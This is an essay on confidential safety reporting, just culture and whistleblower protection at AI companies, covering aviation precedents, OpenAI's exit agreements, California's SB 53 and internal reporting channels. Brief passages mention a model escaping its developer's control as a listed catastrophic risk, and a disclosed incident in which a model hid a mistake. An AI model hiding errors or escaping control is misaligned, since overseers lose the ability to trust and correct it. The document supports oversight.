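A crew member who challenges a colleague in the cockpit can save that flight, but other crews learn from it only if somebody passes the lesson on. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes an airliner that crashed into a mountain in the 1970s after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told pilots at other airlines.

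The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. The FAA recognised that its power to take away pilots' licences would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to run it and receive the reports, as *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. That piece comes from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

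The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot who has misread an instruction and flown at the wrong altitude would go through it like this:

1. She sends NASA a written account, online or by post. Her name and contact details go on a separate part of the form, the identification strip.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with her name still on it. If it describes an accident, they send it to the accident investigators and the FAA, again with her name. She is neither a criminal nor the survivor of an accident, so hers stays with NASA.
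3. An analyst who needs to know more can use the strip to contact her.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to her. It keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything in the account that could identify her or anyone she mentions.
5. If the danger is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA and others who can act, after removing her identity. It also uses reports in newsletters and in an online database.

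The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots, so they understand what a pilot is telling them. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, which means they have no say over her career.

The protection is limited, although people often call it "immunity". The FAA promises not to use her report against her, but it may learn about the wrong altitude in some other way, investigate, and find that she broke the rules. The finding stands, but she pays no fine and keeps her licence if she meets certain conditions. Her mistake must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she is unqualified or incompetent to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have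 known about it, and she can use the returned strip to prove that she sent it in time.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is one of the system's best features. A pilot who suspects that somebody else noticed her error can most easily protect herself by telling NASA what happened within ten days. The system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its NASA newsletter, *CALLBACK*. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

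The total number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer, because more reports may mean more mistakes or more honesty, as with the drug errors Edmondson counted in hospitals. Reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, and the crew who flew into the mountain lacked that information.

### Just culture

The system is an example of just culture, the rule that people can report honest mistakes without punishment while the organisation still disciplines reckless or deliberate violations. Staff hide their errors without this protection, but if it covered everything, a pilot could break rules on purpose and escape punishment by reporting it to NASA afterwards. Helmreich and colleagues also wanted airlines to stop punishing error, and they too excluded wilful violations.

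The rule is easy to apply to an AI company in extreme cases. If an engineer forgets to cut a test environment off from the internet, that is an honest mistake, and the company should want to hear about it within the hour. But an engineer who turns off monitoring because it slows his experiment has deliberately broken a rule, and reporting it afterwards shouldn't excuse him.

Many cases fall in between. For example, the monitoring may make every experiment take twice as long, while the deadline assumes that it doesn't, and half the team may have been turning it off for months with the manager's unspoken approval. An engineer caught doing this did act deliberately, but dismissing him would teach the others who do it to hide it better, and the company would learn nothing about its deadlines. Before deciding, the company should ask whether other competent people in his position were doing the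 same. If they were, the manager has more to explain than the engineer.

The exclusion of accidents is also awkward, because two pilots can make the same mistake and only the one unlucky enough to hit something loses the protection. Investigators do need to know who was flying, but the exclusion removes the protection just when people have most to fear. An AI company that copied it would have to define an accident in advance. Otherwise an engineer whose model has done something alarming on an outside computer won't know whether her report will be protected as a near miss or will incriminate her.

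### Everyday routes in AI companies

Challenge is probably most established in AI companies in research discussions. Researchers expect colleagues to look for faults in their results, and few would call someone a troublemaker for asking about a control experiment. This makes it easier for an evaluator to share strange early findings that she might otherwise keep to herself. It does less to encourage criticism of management, and a researcher who readily criticises a colleague's graph may say nothing about the launch date that affected the work behind it.

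Some teams appoint one person to argue against a plan. The appointment protects her, because everyone knows she is doing what she was told, but it also gives colleagues a reason to discount what she says. The arrangement works better if she has time to look for evidence and if people who actually disagree can still speak for themselves.

Anthropic describes two everyday routes on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices that it updated in July 2026. One is an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. The other is a general forum in which staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. (A third route, an anonymous one, takes reports of possible violations of the company's safety framework.)

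It is sensible to separate urgent reports from general discussion, so that staff can immediately report a customer who appears to be using a model to plan an attack, and can suggest a better test without filing an urgent report. The forum also seems the natural place to raise a half-formed worry. How well it works depends on whether staff get real answers. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many concerns staff raise there, how quickly someone replies and how often a concern leads to a change.

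Anthropic also says that confidentiality protections let employees use these routes without fear of retaliation. That promise covers people who raise concerns, but blameless reporting of near misses needs a further promise to people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who has just accidentally exposed a model to the internet is worried that the company will think she is careless, not that it will retaliate against her for whistleblowing. She couldn't tell from the description on the Hub alone how the company would treat her.

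Many technology companies hold "blameless post-mortems" after a service fails, in which the people involved explain what they did and why, and the group looks for changes to the system instead of a culprit. AI companies employ many engineers who have worked this way, so extending the practice to botched safety tests should not require a big change in culture. But colleagues usually know about an outage before the meeting starts, whereas an engineer who ran a safety test with the wrong settings may be the only person who knows, and she has to decide to tell someone.

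A closer model may be the programme that American Airlines ran with its pilots' union and the FAA. Pilots reported their own errors and safety concerns in confidence within the airline, without risking their jobs. Helmreich and colleagues say the programme received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. The union and the regulator gave pilots some reason to believe that the company would keep its word. An AI company could invite an outside body to play a similar role.

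Sharing near misses between companies is a separate problem. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out that existing AI incident databases recorded harm from released systems but not near misses. They proposed that developers report both harm and near misses to governments, independent experts and each other, and that only companies that contribute receive the others' reports. Such a scheme could have warned the second airline about the mountain. But a company can pass on only the near misses its staff have admitted to, so it has to make the internal promise first.

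### What a small organisation can do

An organisation doesn't need a compliance department for any of these routines. A nonprofit with twelve staff can copy the surgical pause by stopping for ten minutes before it publishes a result or gives a model access to something new. Everyone says what worries them and what they need, starting with the most junior person and ending with the founder. If all twelve attend, each pause takes two hours of staff time. The team should ask only a few questions and change them when the answers become automatic.

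The escalation steps take an afternoon to learn, and the founder has to learn them too. Ideally, he also says in front of everyone which words will always make him stop and listen. He can practise by presenting a plan with a deliberate flaw that a newcomer could spot and seeing how far people escalate before they give up.

Anonymity is much harder to copy. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands who fly similar routes, but in an office of twelve, everyone would know who wrote an unsigned report about Tuesday's experiment. Several small organisations could instead share one person to receive reports, perhaps a retired researcher who works for none of them and takes no money from their funders. She would collect near misses from all of them, remove the names and circulate the lessons every few months. A very specific report could still identify its author, so she should ask the author before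 circulating it.

The organisation can write its own rule on mistakes on a single page. A version adapted from the FAA's might read:

1. If you report an honest mistake within ten days of noticing it, we won't hold it against you in decisions about your pay, your contract or your references.
2. This doesn't cover harm that you intended or a safety rule that you knowingly broke, though we will ask whether the rule was workable.
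3. If it's unclear which kind of mistake it was, someone other than your manager will decide.
4. We will tell you within two weeks what we have changed, or why we have changed nothing.

The promise deliberately leaves out the FAA's five-year condition. That condition suits a regulator dealing with formal violations, but researchers make small errors all the time and would soon stop reporting them if the promise applied only once every five years. The third line is the hardest for a small organisation to honour, because the founder may be everyone's manager. A board member who isn't simply the founder's friend can judge cases instead, or two organisations can agree to judge each other's.

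Whatever the organisation adopts, it should expect the habit to fade, as it did among pilots who had taken refresher courses. Once or twice a year, it could ask an outsider to sit in on an ordinary meeting and note who raised a problem, who interrupted and what happened next. The observer should report back to the whole team without naming anyone, since people who think they are being graded will try to impress the observer.

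## Protection from retaliation in law and contract

Retaliation means harming someone because she raised a concern, whether by dismissing her or by leaving her out of meetings. If an employer breaks a promise not to retaliate, what the employee can do depends on the law and on what she has signed. Courts deal far better with dismissals than with subtler retaliation, because a dismissal has a date, a decision-maker and lost pay.

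### The OpenAI exit agreements

The best-known threat to AI staff was a release that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Vox revealed this on 17 May 2024, in a report quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

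Companies often offer departing staff money to keep quiet, typically some extra salary, and someone who refuses is no worse off than before. Departing OpenAI staff who refused stood to lose pay they had already worked for, which for many was most of their earnings there.

Vox then obtained the documents. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although OpenAI's own terms allowed 60. When one man took legal advice instead of signing, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him he would not be able to take part in future share sales. OpenAI was a private company, so former staff generally had to wait for it to organise a sale, and shares they could never sell would be worth little to them.

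One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. His refusal put about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, at risk, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. AIWI also repeats a claim from the online forum LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said the company had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but if he hadn't, he had unknowingly approved a power to take back his colleagues' vested equity.

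OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. In a memo described by NBC Los Angeles, it told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees. Those still bound had negotiated the mutual promise and were presumably among the more senior.

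The memo did not cover access to share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. This statement gives former employees less protection than a contractual right to sell would.

OpenAI seems never to have carried out its threat to cancel equity, and it had little need to, because nearly everyone signed. Anyone counting acts of retaliation would have found none, even though hundreds of people were required to keep quiet.

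### The complaint to the SEC

The agreements may also have been illegal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has a rule that nobody may impede a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law. In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked it to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their lawyers, lists four alleged violations:

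- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements broke the law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report securities violations.

These claims come from lawyers acting for one side. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, then wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to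 federal authorities. A low number would not have reflected well on the company, because a requirement to ask permission mainly affects people who stay silent rather than ask.

Even a successful complaint might not have cost OpenAI much. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker for exit agreements that made senior staff give up whistleblower rewards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) puts the penalty at $1,000 for each of 148 agreements, and notes that fines for similar violations used to be much larger. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million in January 2024. At Foot Locker's rate, the fine for 500 OpenAI agreements would be $500,000, a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone had at risk.

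The rule also has a narrow purpose. If an evaluator finds that a model can help someone make a weapon, that is a matter for the SEC only if the company has misled investors about it.

### Two disputed departures

Most arguments about retaliation are about why somebody lost a job. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In AIWI's account, which gives her side, her manager approved the paper before executives blocked it, and Google then pushed her out. Gebru had told Google that she would agree on a leaving date unless it met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. She says she never resigned and that Google dismissed her.

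Google said Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI division, told staff that the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before its deadline and left out relevant research. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google had declined them and respected her decision to leave. But Google ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. That is hard to reconcile with simply accepting a resignation whose date she still expected to discuss.

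In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling very capable future systems. He says he had written a memo calling the company's security far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He received a formal warning for this, and says OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. The stated offence was leaking a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers. He maintains that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often sought feedback this way.

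OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure, and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders cannot determine why he left without seeing the document he shared and knowing how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

Both employers cited conduct other than the criticism, as almost any employer would. Either may have been right, or may have acted because of both the conduct and the criticism. Much of whistleblower law consists of rules for deciding such cases when nobody can be sure of the employer's motive.

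### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, was the first US state law with protections written for AI staff. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This includes an evaluator but not a recruiter who overhears something alarming, and it isn't clear whether it includes a product engineer. Independent contractors appear to fall outside the definition, although companies often use them to test models.

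The danger has to be very large. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
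- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count a fall in the value of the company's shares as property damage. It also does not cover discrimination, or harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time. Gebru's paper would have been well outside its scope.

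A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. The act bans contracts that block reports to the people on the list, or reports already protected by an older state law. A company could probably still forbid a departing employee to criticise it in the press, as OpenAI once did. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the ban more broadly, as covering agreements that stop staff from speaking publicly.

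The employee also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". An evaluator with one odd test result that she can't yet explain would struggle to connect it to 50 deaths, so the protection is less useful for early concerns than for well-developed warnings.

The recruiter may do better to report a broken rule. SB 53 requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to follow their own published safety frameworks, so skipping a promised test violates state law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every California-based employee who reports a breach of any state or federal statute. The recruiter would need only reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, not evidence that anyone was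 in danger. Staff therefore have a reason to know their employer's framework well, though companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process for covered employees. To use it, an employee needs only to believe in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The company must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, so it needs a way to reach someone whose name it doesn't know. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company has no duty to share this information with that person, though the wording doesn't forbid it from doing so.

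A monthly update addresses the fear that nobody will act on a report. The quarterly rule for informing directors is slow compared with AI development. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the company could have waited until after the announcement to show directors a report made on the first day, without breaking the rule.

If the company punishes her, under the act she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor, though it need not have been the only or main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. In a case like Aschenbrenner's in which the act covered both the employee and the memo, if he could show that his managers had cited the memo, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed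 him for the leak alone.

The act is weaker on remedies for an employee who wins. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff when deciding whether to do so. The judge can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Bloomberg Government's contributors object that, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, the act doesn't expressly let the employee recover lost income or damages for distress. The employee may still be able to recover these under other laws, but their lawyer would have to argue for them.

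These protections could change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to stop states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to AI. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), a January review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report such breaches. On that timetable the protection now applies, but for the tool's first eight months the directive protected people who used it only if their report also concerned an area such as product safety or personal data.

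The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects people who go public when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which is close to the last principle in the Right to Warn letter. But it protects reports about breaches of EU law, so a report of a danger that breaks no rule may not qualify. The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, who depend mainly on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998.

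Kodama and Chen explain that companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also promise not to retaliate in any form against people who give the authorities information about severe risks, and to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. The ban on retaliation covers negative evaluations and hostile working environments. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta.

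New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no equivalent of the whistleblower chapter in California's SB 53. Staff in New York would rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers employees, former employees and contractors in any industry. It protects those who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 may protect staff at AI companies better than SB 53 does, because it has no threshold of 50 deaths and no list of covered jobs.

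Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025, but it had not become law by January 2026. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone acquire the technology. Aschenbrenner's memo about spies would fit the last category almost exactly. The bill would also override non-disclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements. Arbitration agreements send disputes to a private hearing instead of a court, so without this provision an employee who had signed one could be unable to use the bill's right to sue.

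### Nuclear power and aviation

Congress has already passed laws against retaliation in other dangerous industries. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers, and AIR21, passed in 2000, protects people who report breaches of air safety rules. Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

| | SB 53 | Section 211 | AIR21 | Federal AI bill |
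|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for severe risks | Employees of nuclear operators and their contractors | Employees of airlines, manufacturers and their contractors | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Breaches of nuclear safety law | Breaches of air safety rules | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, security lapses |
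| Telling a manager counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What a winner receives | Court orders and legal fees, with no express damages | Job back, lost pay, damages and costs | Job back, lost pay, damages and costs | Job back, lost pay, damages and fees |

In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the law then protecting nuclear workers from retaliation did not cover a quality inspector who had reported a problem only within his company. Congress extended protection to internal reports in 1992. In the same reform it adopted the "contributing factor" test that AIR21 and SB 53 now share.

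A nuclear or aviation worker can complain to the Department of Labor, which investigates, so she can begin without paying for a lawsuit. Nuclear workers have 180 days to file under section 211 and aviation workers have 90 days under AIR21, so someone who waits in the hope that the problem will resolve itself can lose her case.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also protects nuclear workers. It can fine an operator for retaliation, regardless of what the worker wins in her own case. Operators depend on it for their licences, whereas no American agency licenses AI companies. The Commission's rules forbid employment agreements that would discourage staff from bringing it safety information, so a plant operator could hardly have used OpenAI's exit agreement.

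Money awarded years later may not persuade anyone to speak. In the earlier example with invented figures, an employee expected a report to bring a benefit of $50,000, against a 10% risk of losing $1 million in equity. Suppose a law gives her a 40% chance of winning all of it back. Her expected loss falls from $100,000 to $60,000, which is still more than the benefit, so she keeps quiet. She would need a better than 50% chance of winning to speak, even before counting legal costs and years of worry. Winning may not restore her career either. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and won both of his legal cases, but he received about £10,000 and is still out of work.

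### What a stock-market listing adds

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules, including when they report to their own managers. A report about an AI safety problem can qualify if the company has misled investors about the problem. For example, if a prospectus claims that the company completes certain tests before every launch, an evaluator who says that it skips them may be reporting securities fraud as well as a danger.

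Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee who faces retaliation can go straight to federal court, has years to act instead of the 180 days allowed by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and can win double her lost pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who report to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, but not the SEC, so the ban did not protect him when the company dismissed him.

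The ruling matters most at private companies, where many AI staff work. Suppose an employee at one tells her boss that the company is misleading investors about safety, and he fires her. She can't use Dodd-Frank, because she didn't go to the SEC, and she generally can't use Sarbanes-Oxley, because the company isn't listed. She would have been safer going to the SEC before speaking to her boss, although companies usually say they want staff to raise concerns internally first.

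A stock market listing closes that gap. Staff at Anthropic would gain the protection when a registration of the company's shares takes legal effect, not when the company announces an offering or files a draft with the SEC. Google, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, so their American staff already have it. However, the law is about deceiving investors, and a company does not deceive them if it openly tells them about a danger.

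A stock market listing may also change what staff stand to lose. Former employees can sell listed shares without waiting for the company to organise a sale, so the company can no longer use its control over sales to put pressure on them. OpenAI still had that control after it gave up the threat to cancel equity. Staff can still lose unvested shares.

### The 90% claim

Supporters of whistleblower laws sometimes claim that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. This doesn't show that speaking to a manager is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because the figure is the share of retaliation victims who reported internally. An employee choosing between the two needs to know how many of those who report internally suffer retaliation, as a share of all who do.

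Most people who raise concerns tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most victims of retaliation even if reporting internally were safer than going to a regulator. For example, suppose 960 employees report internally and 40 go straight to a regulator. If employers retaliate against 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, there are 48 victims in the first and four in the second. Internal reporters are then 92% of the victims, although the risk of retaliation was twice as high for those who went to the regulator.

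Retaliation statistics also depend on how researchers classify people who report both internally and externally. Someone who tells her manager, sees no action and then calls a regulator may be counted as an internal reporter, even if her employer retaliated because of the call. AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers it studied had tried internal channels before going outside the organisation. It chose those cases because the people had become known for speaking out, so they can't be used to estimate how often retaliation occurs.

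The claim does support the narrower point that a law protecting only reports to the government will miss most of the people who need it. Congress closed this gap for nuclear workers in 1992, but the Supreme Court left it open under Dodd-Frank in *Digital Realty*.

### The employers' case

Employers have reasonable grounds to resist broad protection. An AI company's most valuable secrets can fit in a short document or a single conversation, and once a competitor learns them, the disclosure can't be undone. Some are also dangerous. Aschenbrenner himself argued that foreign governments would try to steal them, and a company that takes this seriously has to investigate leaks and restrict what staff share.

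These arguments are much stronger against disclosure to the public than against reports to officials. Since 2016 federal law has let people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a rival can't obtain them through a records request. Officials can still leak or lose documents, but a company that would hide a danger from the Attorney General because of that risk is asking others to trust it a good deal.

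Leak investigations also threaten people who had good reasons to speak. AIWI lists a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that later appeared in the news. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm what they said. Such a tool would work as well for identifying someone warning of a danger as for identifying a spy or a gossip. A company could reasonably keep it while requiring someone outside the management chain to approve each search and banning its use to identify people who report to regulators or through the anonymous channel.

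Managers worry most that a poor performer who expects to be dismissed could report a concern and then claim that the dismissal was retaliation. The contributing-factor test makes this fear reasonable, because timing alone can make a dismissal look suspicious. Suppose a researcher misses three deadlines in the spring, reports a safety concern in July and loses his job in August. The company has good evidence that it dismissed him for poor performance if his manager raised the missed deadlines with him at the time. If she only started a file on him in July, it looks as though she was searching for a reason to dismiss him.

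The burden of proof is heavier for companies that manage people informally, as many young ones do, and some managers will put up with bad work to avoid a lawsuit. These are real drawbacks, but the company holds nearly all the evidence about why it dismissed someone, so an employee who had to prove its motive would usually lose, even when it had retaliated against her. The company can prepare by recording problems when they occur, and SB 53 leaves it free to discipline people for unrelated conduct while a case continues.

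### What an employer can promise in a contract

An employer can offer more than the law requires. Anyone negotiating a job at an AI company could ask for terms like these:

1. Nothing you have earned, including the right to sell vested shares, depends on what you sign when you leave or on what you say afterwards.
2. You may speak to any regulator, legislator or lawyer about a risk without asking us or telling us.
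3. We won't ask you to promise not to criticise us. Your duty of confidentiality covers trade secrets, personal data and security details, and we will list examples.
4. If we propose to dismiss you within a year of your raising a concern, someone independent of the managers involved will review the decision first, and your shares will keep vesting until the review ends.
5. These terms also cover contractors, and they continue after you leave.

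The fourth term is the most expensive, because the company may have to keep paying someone who deserves to be dismissed. It also does the most for an employee who can't wait years for a court ruling. Limiting the review to two months would keep the cost down.

SB 53 does not apply to small nonprofits that test models but don't train them, though California's older law does if they employ people there. Their staff have no shares to protect, so a nonprofit could replace the fourth term with three months' pay and a fair reference from someone other than the founder. The contract should also say that staff may speak to the nonprofit's funders. Otherwise a founder could call doing so a breach of confidence, and a junior researcher is unlikely to hire a lawyer to check.

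## Formal channels for safety concerns

Even an employee with a good contract has to decide whom to tell about a concern. Most large companies set up internal channels, which are defined routes for reporting concerns, each with someone responsible for answering. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs, so outsiders can at least work out what is supposed to happen to a report.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company is checking the file for a launch nine days away. The company has promised to test whether the finished model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The results in the file are three weeks old, and further training has since made the model a better programmer, but nobody seems to have repeated the test. Her manager tells her the old results are close enough. She can't tell whether he made a reasonable judgement, forgot the promise or decided to break it.

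### The skipped test at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaches of the law and intentional breaches of the company's rules on safe testing. AI safety concerns include failures to comply with OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and gaps in the launch process. The evaluator's report could fall into either category, depending on her manager's intent.

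If it is misconduct, she can take it to her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a service for anonymous reports that opened in April 2024. It then goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After a check for conflicts of interest, a team takes charge, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
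3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager".
5. The evaluator gets an update within 30 days of her report, barring exceptional circumstances. When the case closes, OpenAI tells her as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow.

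OpenAI prefers employees to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees can still go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts. They may conclude that the right people are dealing with it, or pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended, and communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate". The policy sets no deadline for any of these steps.

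She may be able to get the deadlines applied to her report by mentioning the law. If the published framework does promise the test, skipping it may breach SB 53, and OpenAI treats breaches of laws on safe testing as misconduct, deliberate or not. She could then report the skipped test without accusing her manager of bad intentions. Few employees would think to do this, and OpenAI could make it unnecessary by applying the same deadlines to both kinds of report.

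Even the misconduct deadlines are too slow for her. She should get an acknowledgement within days, but the 30-day update could come three weeks after the launch, and the policy doesn't require a launch to wait for a review.

Anonymity won't help her much either. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone and can send a reporter questions through the line without learning who she is, but her manager will remember that she asked him about the cyberattack test. She would have been harder to identify if she had used the line before speaking to him, though he might then have missed a chance to settle the matter quickly.

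Whether directors hear about her report depends on the people handling it. They may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, and may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". (SB 53's quarterly reports to directors are a separate duty.)

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that OpenAI was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Investigators establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor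 investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

These deadlines are much shorter than 30 days, but the process covers misbehaviour by models. The evaluator could use it if she ran the test and the model misbehaved, for example by hiding a mistake, as in one of the first six incidents OpenAI disclosed. The process doesn't appear to cover a manager's decision not to run the test.

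### The skipped test at Anthropic

Anthropic's published channel covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the evaluator first has to show that skipping the test may be a breach. That could be difficult because, in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It instead commits to publishing Risk Reports that explain its reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Roadmaps contain more concrete plans, but Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. If the cyberattack test was only a goal, skipping it might not count as noncompliance. Her case would be stronger if a Risk Report implied that the company had tested the finished model.

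Earlier versions of the policy gave staff more to report. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was minimal. It also found that requiring tests every three months had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, which is a fair argument for looser rules. But looser rules also leave staff with fewer breaches to report, and a company that adopts them should expect more of their concerns to be about judgement.

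Staff can raise concerns anonymously or under their own names, and can choose who receives them. One recipient is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. At least one other is an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The choice matters here because the officer also approves decisions to deploy models, and the evaluator may be complaining about a launch the officer approved.

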